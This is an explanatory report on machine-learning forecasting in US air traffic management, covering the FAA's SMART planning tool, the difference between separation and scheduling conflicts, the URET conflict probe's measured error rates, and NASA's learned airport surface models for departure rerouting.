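# Machine-learning conflict prediction in air traffic management: safety assurance, human oversight and the controller shortage

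## How aircraft are kept apart, and who decides

Air traffic management moves aircraft through shared airspace without collisions and with as little delay as possible. Air traffic control keeps individual aircraft a safe distance apart, and traffic flow management keeps the number of flights within what runways and airspace can handle. Both rely on forecasts of where aircraft will be. Agencies have computed these forecasts for decades from flight plans, radar and the physics of flight. More recently they have added machine learning, which fits a program to records of past flights. The largest of these machine-learning systems is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), a planning tool that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using around Washington, D.C., in September 2026. On November 10 the FAA extended it to all 22 of its en route centers, the facilities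 that control high-altitude traffic between airports, according to Nelson, in *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers*.

Officials say that SMART finds conflicts before they happen. Judging that claim requires knowing who keeps aircraft apart and the two meanings of "conflict" in air traffic management.

### One flight from Denver to Atlanta

Airlines publish their flight times months ahead. The FAA limits how many flights they may schedule at a few crowded airports, but elsewhere they choose for themselves. The aviation research firm CAPA, in *We've got a real opportunity to do something transformational with AI* (2026), quotes FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford calling the result "a free for all" that the FAA, and in the end a controller, has to sort out.

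Dispatchers are airline employees who plan and support flights alongside the pilots (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*, 2026). On the day of a flight, a dispatcher chooses a route around the weather, an altitude and a fuel load, and files the plan with the FAA. Under US rules, the dispatcher and the captain share responsibility for the plan.

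Traffic managers balance the number of flights against capacity, starting while aircraft are still at the gate. Some work at the FAA's Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which manages traffic flow for the whole country, and others work in en route centers and larger terminal facilities. If they expect thunderstorms to cut the landing rate at Atlanta, they can give Atlanta-bound flights later takeoff times, halt departures to Atlanta for a while, or send traffic around the storms. They do not separate individual aircraft. SMART's suggestions are not binding. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that a proposed reroute goes to the Command Center, then to a local facility, then to the airline, and that either the facility or the airline can decline it.

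Once the crew is ready to taxi, controllers take over. They instruct the pilots and are responsible for keeping aircraft separated. Tower controllers in Denver direct the aircraft to the runway and clear it for takeoff. Terminal controllers, working at radar screens, guide the climb through the busy airspace around the airport. En route controllers handle the cruise, typically from the Denver, Kansas City, Memphis and Atlanta centers. Each center divides its airspace into sectors, and one controller or a small team works each sector. At every boundary, one controller hands the flight to the next and the pilots change radio frequency. Near Atlanta, terminal controllers line the flight up with the other arrivals, and a tower controller clears it to land.

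The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, makes it a principle that everyone must know who is responsible for separation before it begins. ICAO calls the responsible party the "separator" in the operational concept it put before a 2003 conference. The separator can be the crew, as it often is for small aircraft flying by sight. For an airliner in US cruise airspace, it is the controller.

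### Separation minima

Controllers must keep aircraft at least a set distance apart, called the separation minimum. The horizontal figures below come from the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* and the vertical ones from its *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification*, both parts of the order that US controllers follow. Miles are nautical miles.

| Where | Minimum |
|---|---|
| En route, below 60,000 feet | 5 miles |
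| En route, in designated areas up to 23,000 feet with reliable close-range tracking | 3 miles |
| Terminal airspace, in most cases | 3 miles |
| Last 10 miles before landing, at runways that meet extra conditions | 2.5 miles |
| Vertically, up to 41,000 feet | 1,000 feet |
| Vertically, above 41,000 feet | 2,000 feet |

Two aircraft need either vertical or horizontal spacing. A flight 1,000 feet above another may pass directly over it. Under FAA rules, eastbound flights up to 41,000 feet normally cruise at odd thousands of feet and westbound flights at even thousands, so the nearest oncoming traffic to the Denver flight at 35,000 feet is normally at 34,000 or 36,000. Flights need more distance behind large aircraft, whose wingtips leave violent swirls of air. A small aircraft needs 5 miles behind a heavy jet, and 8 behind a slow, low-flying "super", the heaviest class.

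These distances are short at jet speed. An airliner cruising at 450 knots covers 7.5 miles a minute, so two flying toward each other at the same altitude would close a 5-mile gap in 20 seconds.

### Three layers of protection

ICAO's concept arranges the defenses against collision in three layers, which differ mainly in prediction horizon, meaning how far ahead a forecast looks.

Planning comes first, from months to hours ahead. ICAO calls this "strategic conflict management", where "strategic" means only that it happens before the tactical work of separating aircraft. It includes designing routes and airspace, balancing demand against capacity, and sequencing traffic into orderly flows, so that controllers have to step in less often. ICAO acknowledges that nobody can predict the weather or its effect on capacity exactly, and that planners have to act without knowing for certain how any one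 measure will affect the traffic as a whole.

The second layer is separation, which works minutes ahead. ICAO describes it as a loop in which the separator detects a conflict from the aircraft's present positions and predicted trajectories (their paths in three dimensions and time), chooses a solution, passes it to the pilots, and checks that it works. US en route controllers have two software aids for detecting conflicts. The conflict probe lists possible conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead, and the conflict alert warns when two aircraft are about to lose separation.

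If that fails, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on board the aircraft has seconds to act. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, independently of the ground. A 2024 FAA presentation puts the first advisory, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft, at 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, and the second, which tells the crew to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, at 15 to 35 seconds before. Authority then shifts away from the controller, and the International Federation of Airworthiness notes that pilots will at times follow TCAS against a controller's instruction. Under guidance that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, a crew that does not respond to the second advisory effectively takes on responsibility for separation.

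According to ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003), designers may not count collision avoidance, the last layer, when they calculate how safe their separation is, and it must not depend on the components that provide separation. The planning layer has no such independence, because its output is the traffic that controllers then have to separate. Two layers beneath it can catch the consequences of a bad plan, which is a fair reason to treat a planning tool as less dangerous than a tool that instructs pilots. But if a faulty forecast sends too many flights into one sector, the controller there has to handle the extra traffic. The controllers' international federation, IFATCA, told the same 2003 conference that designers need to respect the different nature of the layers.

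### Two meanings of "conflict"

Suppose the Denver flight is over Arkansas at 35,000 feet, and a flight from Dallas to New York is approaching its path at the same altitude. The forecast shows them passing 3 miles apart in eight minutes. This is a separation conflict, meaning that two aircraft are predicted to come closer together than the separation minimum. The controller resolves it by turning one of them a few degrees or changing its altitude.

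Now suppose storms cut Atlanta to 70 landings an hour, and airlines have scheduled 95 arrivals between five and six o'clock. This is a scheduling conflict, a forecast that more flights will need a runway or piece of airspace at one time than it can handle. No two aircraft are near each other, and the Denver flight may not have left the gate. Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues* (2026) describes a common case, in which aircraft are allowed to take off with too little regard for how many others are due to land at the same airport at the same time, and end up in holding patterns. The remedy is to delay or reroute some of the flights, and the choice of flights hardly matters.

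Looking further ahead also affects the two kinds of forecast differently. If the forecast wind along a flight's path is wrong by 5 knots, the aircraft will be 7.5 miles from its predicted position after an hour and a half. That error is bigger than the separation minimum, so a forecast made that far ahead cannot reliably predict whether two particular aircraft will pass too close. The same error has little effect on an hourly count of arrivals, because the aircraft is only a minute early or late.

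ICAO's terminology is partly responsible for the confusion over the word "conflict". ICAO defines a conflict as a situation in which separation minima may be compromised, but it also includes the balancing of demand and capacity in "conflict management". A planner who talks of "deconflicting" a schedule is therefore using standard industry language, but outsiders are likely to think the planner is talking about collisions.

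Statements about SMART mix up separation conflicts and schedule conflicts, sometimes within a sentence. Feller (2026), in *FAA accepting bids for AI system to assist air traffic controllers*, quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy saying that "a controller will get a notice" and could alter one aircraft's path slightly "an hour and a half or two hours before the conflict even happens", compared with 15 minutes today. Altering one aircraft's path is how controllers resolve separation conflicts, and 15 minutes is conflict-probe range, but two hours is flow-planning range. Feller's own summary of the remarks describes schedule conflicts and bottlenecks at busy airports, which fits the tool much better. Bedford's version in May, as CAPA reported it, was to look ahead at the September schedule and "deconflict it", which can only refer to schedule conflicts.

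The written material is ambiguous in the same way. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, promises to identify "potential conflicts before they occur". The problem it describes is mismatched plans. Airlines and the FAA work from different data, and the mismatch surfaces only when flights are at the gate, taxiing or already airborne. But the fact sheet also describes controllers keeping aircraft separated with SMART's help. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) summarises the officials' case as reducing "congestion and conflicts in the air", which covers both planning and separation.

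Accounts also differ on who uses SMART. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that local controllers accept its suggestions, while ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* assigns that decision to the leaders of local facilities. The plainest account comes from Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, the company that builds SMART. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), he describes it as a tool for traffic managers that leaves separation to controllers. He was partly answering Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, who had objected to an "unproven AI air traffic control system" over his district. Beyer's alarm makes much more sense if the predicted conflicts are near-collisions than if they are queues.

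Nearly all the fuller descriptions of SMART present it as a tool for managing queues. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reported at the launch that the tool was meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. Airlines for America, the big carriers' trade association, nonetheless praised its "potential to strengthen safety" in a statement that WWNO carried. Both can be right, since a sector is easier to control when it isn't overfull. But that safety benefit is indirect, and a good record of forecasting demand would not be evidence that a system can spot two aircraft closing on each other.

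### What a machine-learning forecast is

Machine learning means fitting a program's internal numbers to past data instead of writing its rules by hand. To predict how long the Denver flight will take, for example, engineers collect data on thousands of past flights, including each flight's aircraft type, winds, hour of departure, runway in use and actual duration. The program uses its internal numbers to turn the facts known about a flight into a guess at its duration. A training procedure compares the guess with the real duration, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times across the whole collection. The engineers then test the program on flights they kept out of training. The program is hard to inspect because the effect of headwinds, for instance, is contained somewhere in what may be millions of numbers instead of in a written rule. The method also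 assumes that future flights will resemble past ones. Errors can grow without warning when an airport changes its runways or a storm is unlike any in the data. Engineers call such a difference between training conditions and conditions of use distribution shift.

Chatbots are products of machine learning too, but they generate text, a word or part of a word at a time, according to what is likely to come next, and they are known for stating falsehoods fluently. A forecasting model produces quantities, such as an arrival time or the number of flights in a sector at 5:15. It can be badly wrong, but anyone with the radar record can measure the error that same evening. FedScoop describes SMART as "predictive AI", meaning this forecasting kind. SMART's recommendations are harder to score than its forecasts, because once a flight has taken the suggested route, nobody can observe how long the other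 route would have taken.

### Validation, certification and safety assurance

Validation means checking that a system does what its users need under real operating conditions. A forecast that closely matches the radar record could still fail validation if it reaches traffic managers too late for them to act on it. Certification is an authority's formal confirmation that a system meets set requirements. Safety assurance is the broader process of assembling and reviewing structured evidence, including validation results, that a system is acceptably safe.

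The FAA uses these terms a little differently. In its *Safety Management System Manual* (2026), "safety assurance" covers only the processes that use data to check whether an organization meets its safety objectives and whether its risk controls work. "Development assurance" covers evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The nearest thing to validation is an "independent operational assessment", in which safety staff from outside the office introducing a system evaluate it in an operational environment. The FAA does this only for systems it designates. The agency accepts risks that it rates medium or low and bars a change whose risk stays high, so "safe" does not mean free of risk.

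The FAA both runs the US air traffic system and supervises it. Its Air Traffic Organization provides the service, and its Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service oversees that organization. Some changes need the oversight office's approval before they take effect. For others, the office has delegated its authority, and the Air Traffic Organization may go ahead if it gives notice within 30 days.

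## The conflict probe in US centers: how a future conflict is calculated

A controller watching the Denver and Dallas flights converge over Arkansas has to judge whether they will still be 5 miles apart when their paths cross several minutes later. US controllers once judged this from the radar picture and paper strips printed with each flight's details. The conflict probe now does this calculation for them, without machine learning. Winds, pilots and late departures cause the errors that limit it, and they also affect machine-learning forecasts of the same event.

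### From a MITRE prototype to the center computers

The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the FAA, built the first version, the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET). The FAA installed it at the Indianapolis center in January 1996, according to *Air Traffic Control* (1998), a review by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. *User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) Benefits During Free Flight Phase 1*, by Celio, Walker and McFarland of MITRE (2000), describes what followed. At first URET ran a check only when a controller asked for one, but it soon checked flights continuously. Controllers at Indianapolis and Memphis began using it daily in 1997, and by early 2000 it was running 22 hours a day at both centers. The FAA planned to have it in seven centers by the end of 2002. AIN's *URET Comes Online at En Route Centers* (2006) reported it working in all 20 centers of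 the contiguous states.

URET ran alongside the Host, the centers' main computer at the time, which processed radar data and flight plans. ERAM has since replaced the Host and its backup, according to the FAA's overview *En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM)*. This is the system that failed at the Los Angeles center in 2014, and the probe is now one of its functions. The FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, part of the order that controllers follow, calls the probe the En Route Decision Support Tool. An older edition of the chapter set out much the same duties under the name URET.

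### From flight plan to alert

The probe builds a trajectory for every flight in the center or about to enter it. It takes the horizontal path from the filed route, and the likely speed and rates of climb and descent from performance data for the aircraft type. It uses National Weather Service forecasts of wind and temperature to convert airspeed into ground speed. It also applies local rules, such as an altitude at which arrivals must cross a sector boundary. The trajectory gives the flight's predicted position and altitude for each moment up to 20 minutes ahead.

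The software then uses radar reports to correct its prediction. It surrounds each predicted position with a box, which is smaller for aircraft with better navigation equipment (Rozen, 2001, *Functional Performance Assessment of the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET)*). When radar shows an aircraft outside its box, the software recalculates the trajectory to fit the aircraft's actual speed and rate of climb.

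Next, the software compares trajectories two at a time. *Solution space path planning* (2026), which proposes a routing algorithm for en route controllers, gives the usual geometry. Let Δp be the present position of one aircraft relative to the other, and Δv its velocity relative to the other. The two are closest after a time

t = −(Δv · Δp) / |Δv|²

and the distance between them is then |Δp + tΔv|. If that distance is under 5 miles and the vertical gap is too small as well, the pair is in conflict.

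Suppose the Denver and Dallas flights both cruise at 450 knots, or 7.5 miles a minute, on tracks at right angles. The Dallas flight is 62.1 miles ahead of the Denver flight and 57.9 miles to its right, and is crossing toward the left. Relative to the Denver flight, it moves 7.5 miles a minute backward and 7.5 to the left. The formula gives (7.5 × 62.1 + 7.5 × 57.9) / (7.5² + 7.5²) = 900 / 112.5, which is 8 minutes. By then the Dallas flight has moved 60 miles in each direction, to a point 2.1 miles ahead of the Denver flight and 2.1 miles to its left. The gap is 3 miles, so they are in conflict. Real routes bend, so the routing algorithm tests one pair of straight segments at a time.

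Two people often work a busy sector. The radar controller watches the radar and talks to pilots, and the data controller helps with planning. URET drew a predicted conflict on a screen beside the data controller's radar display, typically as two bright red lines converging on the point where the aircraft would come too close (Sheridan, 2008). *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) examined a later version for the FAA. In that version, a red number counts the conflicts predicted for a flight. A yellow number means that the boxes around two aircraft would come too close, although their predicted paths would not. The radar controller's screen showed no probe alerts.

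The controller can enter a trial plan, such as a new altitude, and the probe tests it against the other traffic before anyone instructs the pilot. FAA rules direct controllers to scan for alerts and act on them as early as practical. The same rules require them to separate aircraft by radar and forbid them to use the predicted positions for this.

The conflict alert is a much simpler program that extends each aircraft's present speed and heading for two or three minutes, so it doesn't account for turns in the flight plan. The probe uses the planned route but relies on controllers to keep it up to date. When a controller turns an aircraft by voice and does not type the change into the computer, the probe keeps predicting from the old path until the aircraft leaves its box. Celio and colleagues suspected that busy controllers fail to enter changes more often, which would shorten the warnings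 when controllers most need them.

### What the field evaluations found

MITRE's case for the probe began with errors that controllers did not see coming. Celio and colleagues cite an analysis of 85 controller errors at the Atlanta center between 1992 and 1995 that let aircraft come closer than the separation minimum. In 73% of them, the controller did not know the error was developing. MITRE then ran URET on similar errors at Indianapolis and Memphis. For the 21 with reliable data, the alert would have come an average of 7 minutes ahead. This is good evidence that the software could detect such conflicts, but it does not show that a busy controller would have looked at the screen.

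The savings were more speculative. If controllers could rely on the probe, the FAA could remove some of the fixed routes and altitude limits it imposes to keep traffic simple. In one simulation, removing nearly all of them saved $620 million a year. Experience at the two centers and the opinions of participating controllers suggested that 30 to 50 percent of that amount was attainable, but nobody had measured savings on that scale.

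GAO found that URET's performance figures came from traffic at two centers and had not been independently validated. The FAA's technical center began its own validation in October 1997 but had not finished when GAO completed its work the following January. Meanwhile, the FAA was basing the requirements for the production version on the existing performance data, so if those data were unrepresentative, the requirements would have the same flaw.

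Counting the probe's errors directly is difficult because controllers prevent nearly all the conflicts it predicts. Rozen, who worked at MITRE, measured the gap between predicted and actual positions and used it to calculate how often the probe would be wrong. He used two five-hour recordings from August 1999 and February 2000, each with more than 5,000 flights. The average warning came about 9 minutes before the predicted conflict, or 10 minutes for red alerts. Two aircraft that would actually pass 5.01 miles apart, just over the legal minimum, had about a 50% chance of setting off a false alert. At 15 miles the chance was about 1%. The missed conflicts were as follows, with a range for the two recordings.

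| Actual closest distance | No alert 5 minutes before | No alert 1 minute before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 miles | 0.4–0.6% | 0.01–0.03% |
| 3 miles | 1.7–2.2% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 5 miles | 5.6–6.6% | 1.4–1.9% |

The probe was thus least likely to miss the most dangerous encounters. But these results mostly describe good days, because MITRE usually chose samples from days without storm reroutes and with few ground delays. It also left out some flights with very large errors, such as those in holding patterns, and the calculation ignored errors in altitude.

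False alerts made up less than 1% of the problem reports that Indianapolis and Memphis controllers filed, and missed conflicts about 10%. In most of the reported misses, URET had detected the conflict but alerted a different sector, or alerted the right one later than the controller expected. Twelve years later, Rein and colleagues wrote that controllers generally thought the probe produced an unacceptable number of false alerts. Both findings could be true if controllers reported apparent malfunctions but put up with needless warnings.

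Rein and colleagues supported the complaint by reworking FAA tests on traffic from the Washington and Chicago centers. At Washington, the existing probe caught about 92% of conflicts, but only about 10% of its alerts were valid. Better settings and trajectory modeling raised the valid share to about 20%. At Chicago, the valid share rose from 12% to about 25%, and the share of conflicts caught rose from 94% to 99%.

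False alerts can outnumber real ones even when the software rarely makes a mistake, because so few pairs of aircraft are on course for a conflict. At Washington, the improved probe raised false alerts on only 3.5% of the harmless encounters in the test, but there were so many of those encounters that most of its alerts were false. The probe's measured accuracy also depends on which encounters are counted. Rein and colleagues calculated that the best Washington version was right 96% of the time if every harmless pair it ignored counted as a correct prediction, and 19% if none did. Some of those pairs were more than 20 miles apart, too far to worry any controller.

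Descents are particularly hard for the probe. Airlines prefer to fly them with the engines near idle to save fuel, but the probe's settings and performance data suit the more powered descents that controllers usually arrange. The probe also cannot receive the crew's intended descent speed. Gaydos, Liao and colleagues (2013) simulated arrivals to Denver in *Analysis of Conflict Detection Performance for Trajectory-Based Descent Operations* and found that new settings alone would not fix the problem, because false alerts stayed too frequent. The simulation left out wind errors and differences in aircraft weight, so real descents would probably have been even harder to predict.

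### The probability of a conflict

All these error rates follow from the distance at which the software expects two aircraft to pass and the size of its usual error. Call the predicted miss distance m. Give it a sign, positive if one aircraft passes ahead of the other and negative if it passes behind. Suppose that the actual distance varies around m in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The two aircraft conflict if the actual distance lies between −s and s, where s is the separation minimum. The probability of that is

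P = Φ((s − m)/σ) − Φ((−s − m)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This version has only one dimension and ignores altitude, but it is enough to show the effect of the error.

If s = 5 miles, σ = 3 and m = 8, the predicted pass is safe by 3 miles. The two terms are Φ(−1), or 0.16, and Φ(−4.33), which is nearly zero, so the probability of conflict is 0.16. On a collision course, where m = 0, the terms are Φ(1.67) and Φ(−1.67), and the probability is 0.90. The table repeats the calculation for other errors and distances.

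| Error σ | Predicted miss 0 miles | Predicted miss 8 miles | Predicted miss 20 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mile | 1.00 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 3 miles | 0.90 | 0.16 | under 0.01 |
| 15 miles | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

With an error of 15 miles, the forecast barely distinguishes a collision course from a safe pass. Aircraft pairs predicted to be on a collision course have about a one-in-four chance of conflict, and pairs predicted to pass safely at 8 miles are almost as risky. A controller who acted on every predicted collision course would act needlessly about three times in four, but ignoring those predictions would mean ignoring the real conflicts among them.

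The formula also explains Rozen's 50% figure at 5.01 miles. When the true distance is almost exactly the limit, an error is as likely to push the prediction below 5 miles as above it. More accurate forecasts narrow the range of distances where this happens, but some pairs will always fall inside it. In this simple version, his 1% figure at 15 miles corresponds to a σ of about 4.3 miles.

URET timed its alerts by how probable each conflict was. It reported the most likely conflicts 20 minutes ahead and held back the least likely until about 10 minutes ahead. By then, new radar reports had often shown that there was no problem. According to Rozen, the delay removed about a third of the nuisance alerts.

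Engineers can calculate the probability of a conflict without assuming a bell curve. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Methodology for Aircraft Conflict Detection Under Wind Uncertainty* (2024) uses an ensemble, a set of slightly different wind forecasts that the European weather center issues together. Software plans each flight under the ensemble's winds and calculates the probability from the spread in the resulting distances between aircraft.

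### Why takeoff times matter so much

Errors in predicted position along the route grow with the prediction horizon. The 5-knot wind error that produces a 7.5-mile position error after an hour and a half produces only a 1.7-mile error after 20 minutes. When two aircraft at equal speeds cross at right angles and their errors are independent, the error in the miss distance is the same size as the along-track error of either aircraft. A σ of a few miles is therefore reasonable for 20-minute predictions of cruising aircraft.

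Two hours ahead, many of the aircraft are still at the gate, and the wind is a minor problem. At 450 knots, a flight that takes off one minute late stays 7.5 miles behind its predicted position unless it speeds up, which is more than the separation minimum. If two crossing flights each have takeoff times uncertain by two minutes, σ is 15 miles, as in the bottom row of the table. A slow pushback or a short line for the runway easily takes two minutes. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) lists departures from schedule among the main sources of uncertainty in air traffic, along with storms and rare events such as lost radio contact. For single aircraft, it adds unknown weight, airline habits, pilots' intentions and local weather.

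Predictions of aircraft counts are much more reliable. Suppose one flight a minute should reach a sector, and each flight's time is uncertain by two minutes, independently of the others. The number arriving in a quarter of an hour then has a standard deviation of about 1.5 flights around an expected 15. For a full hour it is still about 1.5, but around an expected 60, because only flights near the start and end of the period can slip in or out. The calculation fails when something delays many flights at once, such as a thunderstorm over a hub. Even over short periods, adding up flight plans is not enough to predict the count. *Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* (2026), which measures demand by aircraft counts, points out that plans and estimated entry times do not by themselves determine how many aircraft will appear.

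Software can usefully forecast separation conflicts between particular pairs of cruising aircraft twenty minutes ahead, though with many false alerts. Two hours ahead, it can forecast that a sector or runway will have too many flights, but not which two will come within 5 miles of each other.

### The FAA's account of its 18 minutes

FAA administrator Bedford said in May that existing computing power lets controllers see 18 minutes ahead. AIN's *FAA Eyeing AI, Machine Learning To Optimize Airspace, Scheduling* reports that he wants to use AI and cloud computing to project the paths of about 55,000 flights from their speed, direction, altitude and the winds, and to remove conflicts before the aircraft take off.

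The 18 minutes is about right as an outer limit, since the probe looks up to 20 minutes ahead, although URET's alerts came closer to 9 or 10 minutes ahead on average. His explanation for the limit is weaker. The probe has projected flights from speed, altitude and forecast winds since the 1990s. More computing would help with scale, because 55,000 flights make about 1.5 billion possible pairs, but it can't establish that the Denver flight will push back four minutes late. MITRE's engineers also deliberately delayed alerts because the early ones were so often wrong.

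Bedford also said that controllers who move an aircraft with the "18-minute conflict probe" have no idea whether its new path will conflict with traffic in the next sector. Trial planning is meant to check this, and MITRE linked the Indianapolis and Memphis systems in 1998 so that each could include the other's flights. His complaint is fair when a controller turns an aircraft by voice without entering the change, or works alone and has no time for the second screen.

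Much of the rest of his case concerns scheduling conflicts, and simple arithmetic supports that part. His example was seven airlines all wanting to land at LaGuardia at two in the afternoon, which a count can reveal even three months ahead. The FAA could also make long-range forecasts of separation more accurate by having aircraft reach set points at set times, as in the arrival procedures that Gaydos and colleagues studied.

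### What learned predictors add

Recent research has used machine learning mainly to shrink σ, or to replace the bell curve with a distribution closer to how aircraft really fly. Climbs and descents are an obvious target, because conventional software often relies on the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), a set of performance figures from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, which gives each aircraft type one standard profile. Pepper and colleagues keep BADA's energy equations, so that every prediction is physically possible, but replace its fixed speed, thrust and drag with values drawn from a model fitted to past flights. Running the program many times produces a realistic range of climbs. *Probabilistic Simulation of Aircraft Descent via a Physics-Informed Machine Learning Approach* (2025) applied a similar method to 116,066 descents in British airspace, and its mean error in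 time was about a tenth of BADA's.

Most other new methods predict only a minute or two ahead, the range of the conflict alert. Figuet, Krauth and Barry (2026), in *Generative Short-Term Aircraft Trajectory Prediction with Conditional Flow Matching*, trained a program on a million examples from one month of traffic above 19,500 feet over Switzerland. Each example paired a minute of flight with the minute that followed. The program turns random numbers step by step into a plausible path, so each new set gives another possible future. To estimate the danger after two aircraft had lost separation, they generated many futures and used them to calculate the probability of a collision. Existing alerts extend each aircraft's path in a straight line, which can make a routine turn look like a near miss. The method would help safety analysts sort real dangers from false ones in recorded traffic.

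Petit, Torun and colleagues (2026), in *FlowATC*, used the same technique for low-altitude traffic around San Francisco, with 12 days of position reports from April 2026. They tested it on 63,016 stretches of flight, predicting about two minutes ahead. A program that assumed constant speed and direction was off by an average of 1.9 miles at the end. A conventional neural network that gave a single answer was off by 1.5 miles, and one prediction from the largest version of FlowATC by 1.2 miles. When the mid-sized version made 20 predictions and the researchers scored only the closest, the error fell to 0.3 miles.

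Papers in this field tend to feature figures like that last one, which make the programs look more accurate than they would be in use, because a controller does not know in advance which of 20 futures will come true. *ASCENT* (2026), which predicts flights near airports without control towers, also reports the best of 20. Its final error is 0.26 kilometers, against 4.16 for assuming constant speed and direction, which produces only one prediction. Generating several futures is still useful, because if half the aircraft at some point turn left and half go straight, a program that predicts one path and is trained to minimize its average squared error will predict a path between the two, which no aircraft flies.

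Where aircraft turn depends partly on controllers' instructions, which position reports do not contain. *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data* (2026) gives this as a reason why short-range learned predictors are of limited use en route, where controllers' clearances drive what aircraft do. FlowATC also lacks these instructions, and it predicts one aircraft at a time. The FlowATC paper proposes its output as an input to later estimates of conflict risk but does not test it on conflicts.

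For that purpose, the spread of the 20 futures matters more than the one closest to the actual path. Petit and colleagues measured the spread by checking how much probability each version gave to the aircraft's actual position. The larger versions had smaller position errors than the smallest one, but they scored worse on this test at the end of the two minutes. A program that is too sure of a wrong path would report almost no chance of a conflict on the path the aircraft actually takes.

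## NASA's cloud rerouting service and other learned predictors in live use

The machine-learning systems that agencies have put into live use mostly forecast runways, taxi times and routes. These forecasts help with scheduling conflicts but not separation conflicts. The best documented system is NASA's Digital Flight Rerouting Capability (called Collaborative Digital Departure Reroute in earlier papers), which finds departing flights quicker routes out of congested airspace. NASA began live trials at Dallas in November 2020, later added Houston, and is now transferring the service to the FAA and airlines, according to its summary *Digital Flight Rerouting Capability*.

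### How a flight gets a new route

The terminal airspace around Dallas has 16 exit points, four on each side, and several airports share them. When a storm closes three of the four eastern exits, eastbound departures all have to use the last one, often with extra miles between them. Planes then queue on the taxiways, even if the northern and southern exits are nearly idle.

An airline cannot simply file a new plan, because the FAA locks the route about 45 minutes before pushback, and storms change faster than that. Coupe, Bhadoria and colleagues, in *ATD-2 Field Evaluation of Pre-Departure Trajectory Option Set Reroutes*, describe how the service gets around the lock. Each airline lists the alternative routes it would accept for a flight and sets a threshold for each, the delay it would have to save to be worth flying. The software then calculates two savings:

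saving at takeoff = taxi time on the filed route − taxi time on the alternative

saving at arrival = saving at takeoff − extra flying time

Suppose a flight from Dallas to New York would taxi for 40 minutes if it left by the east side and 22 minutes if it left by the north, but the northern route would add 6 minutes in the air. By the northern route, it would take off 18 minutes earlier and arrive 12 minutes earlier. If the airline's threshold is a takeoff at least 15 minutes earlier, the dispatcher's screen lists the flight as a candidate for rerouting. The screen also shows how much time other flights would save, since the flights behind it in the queue would each move up a place.

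The dispatcher can ignore the suggestion or submit it. Traffic managers at the tower, the terminal facility and the en route center have the same display and get an alert when a request is waiting. If they approve it, the dispatcher and the pilots confirm the new route, and air traffic staff enter it in the FAA's flight data system and clear the crew to fly it. The clearance takes about a minute if the aircraft can receive it as a digital message. Otherwise a controller reads out the whole route and the crew types it in, which can take four or five minutes. In the first trial, a third of the flights that airlines submitted had the digital link, compared with over half of those approved.

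### What the machine learns

Engineers modeled the airports by hand in the first version, without machine learning. They drew a network of each airport's gates, taxiways and runways, wrote local controllers' habits into decision rules, and assumed each aircraft would take the shortest path at a typical speed. This worked well at Dallas, but engineers would have had to repeat the work for every new airport.

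*Machine Learning Airport Surface Model*, by Coupe, Amblard and colleagues, describes the replacement. It predicts which runways the airport will use and in which direction, the runway for each flight, the taxi time if nothing is in the way, and the landing time of each arrival. A conventional scheduler adds the predicted taxi time to the airline's estimate of when the flight will push back, then adjusts takeoff times until they satisfy every known restriction. The whole process repeats every 30 seconds. All the savings depend on the takeoff time, which is calculated partly from learned predictions.

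NASA trained XGBoost to predict the runway each departing aircraft actually used, from inputs including the airport's current layout and the exit point in the flight plan. XGBoost builds many small decision trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

Engineers hold back part of their archive of past flights to test a model. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Aeolus*, warn that many benchmarks split their records at random into training and test sets, which can leak information from the future and inflate a model's score. For example, flights from the same stormy afternoon at the same airport can end up in both sets, so the training set reveals how late that afternoon ran, which would not be known when predicting future delays. To avoid the leak, Xu and colleagues split 287,845 US flights from the first half of June 2024 in date order. A simple neural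 network scored 0.600 at predicting late arrivals, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

This kind of leak cannot happen in live operation, because the flights have not happened yet. NASA compared the learned and hand-built versions on Dallas traffic from April 29 to September 16, 2022, with these results.

| Forecast | Hand-built | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Departure runway correct, Dallas/Fort Worth | 94.2% | 93.2% |
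| Arrival runway correct, Dallas/Fort Worth | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Landing time within 2 minutes, Dallas/Fort Worth | 66.1% | 78.9% |
| Takeoff time within 5 minutes, Dallas/Fort Worth | 62.5% | 63.7% |
| Takeoff time within 5 minutes, Love Field | 57.9% | 73.8% |

Machine learning did better in the first row than it appears. Controllers had told the hand-built version how they meant to assign departure runways, so it wasn't really predicting them, and the learned version came within a point of it without that help. The landing-time results are a little less impressive. The old method predicted landings 1.3 minutes too early on average and the learned one 0.3 minutes too early, but the spread of the errors barely narrowed. Shifting the old forecasts later by a constant might have captured much of the gain.

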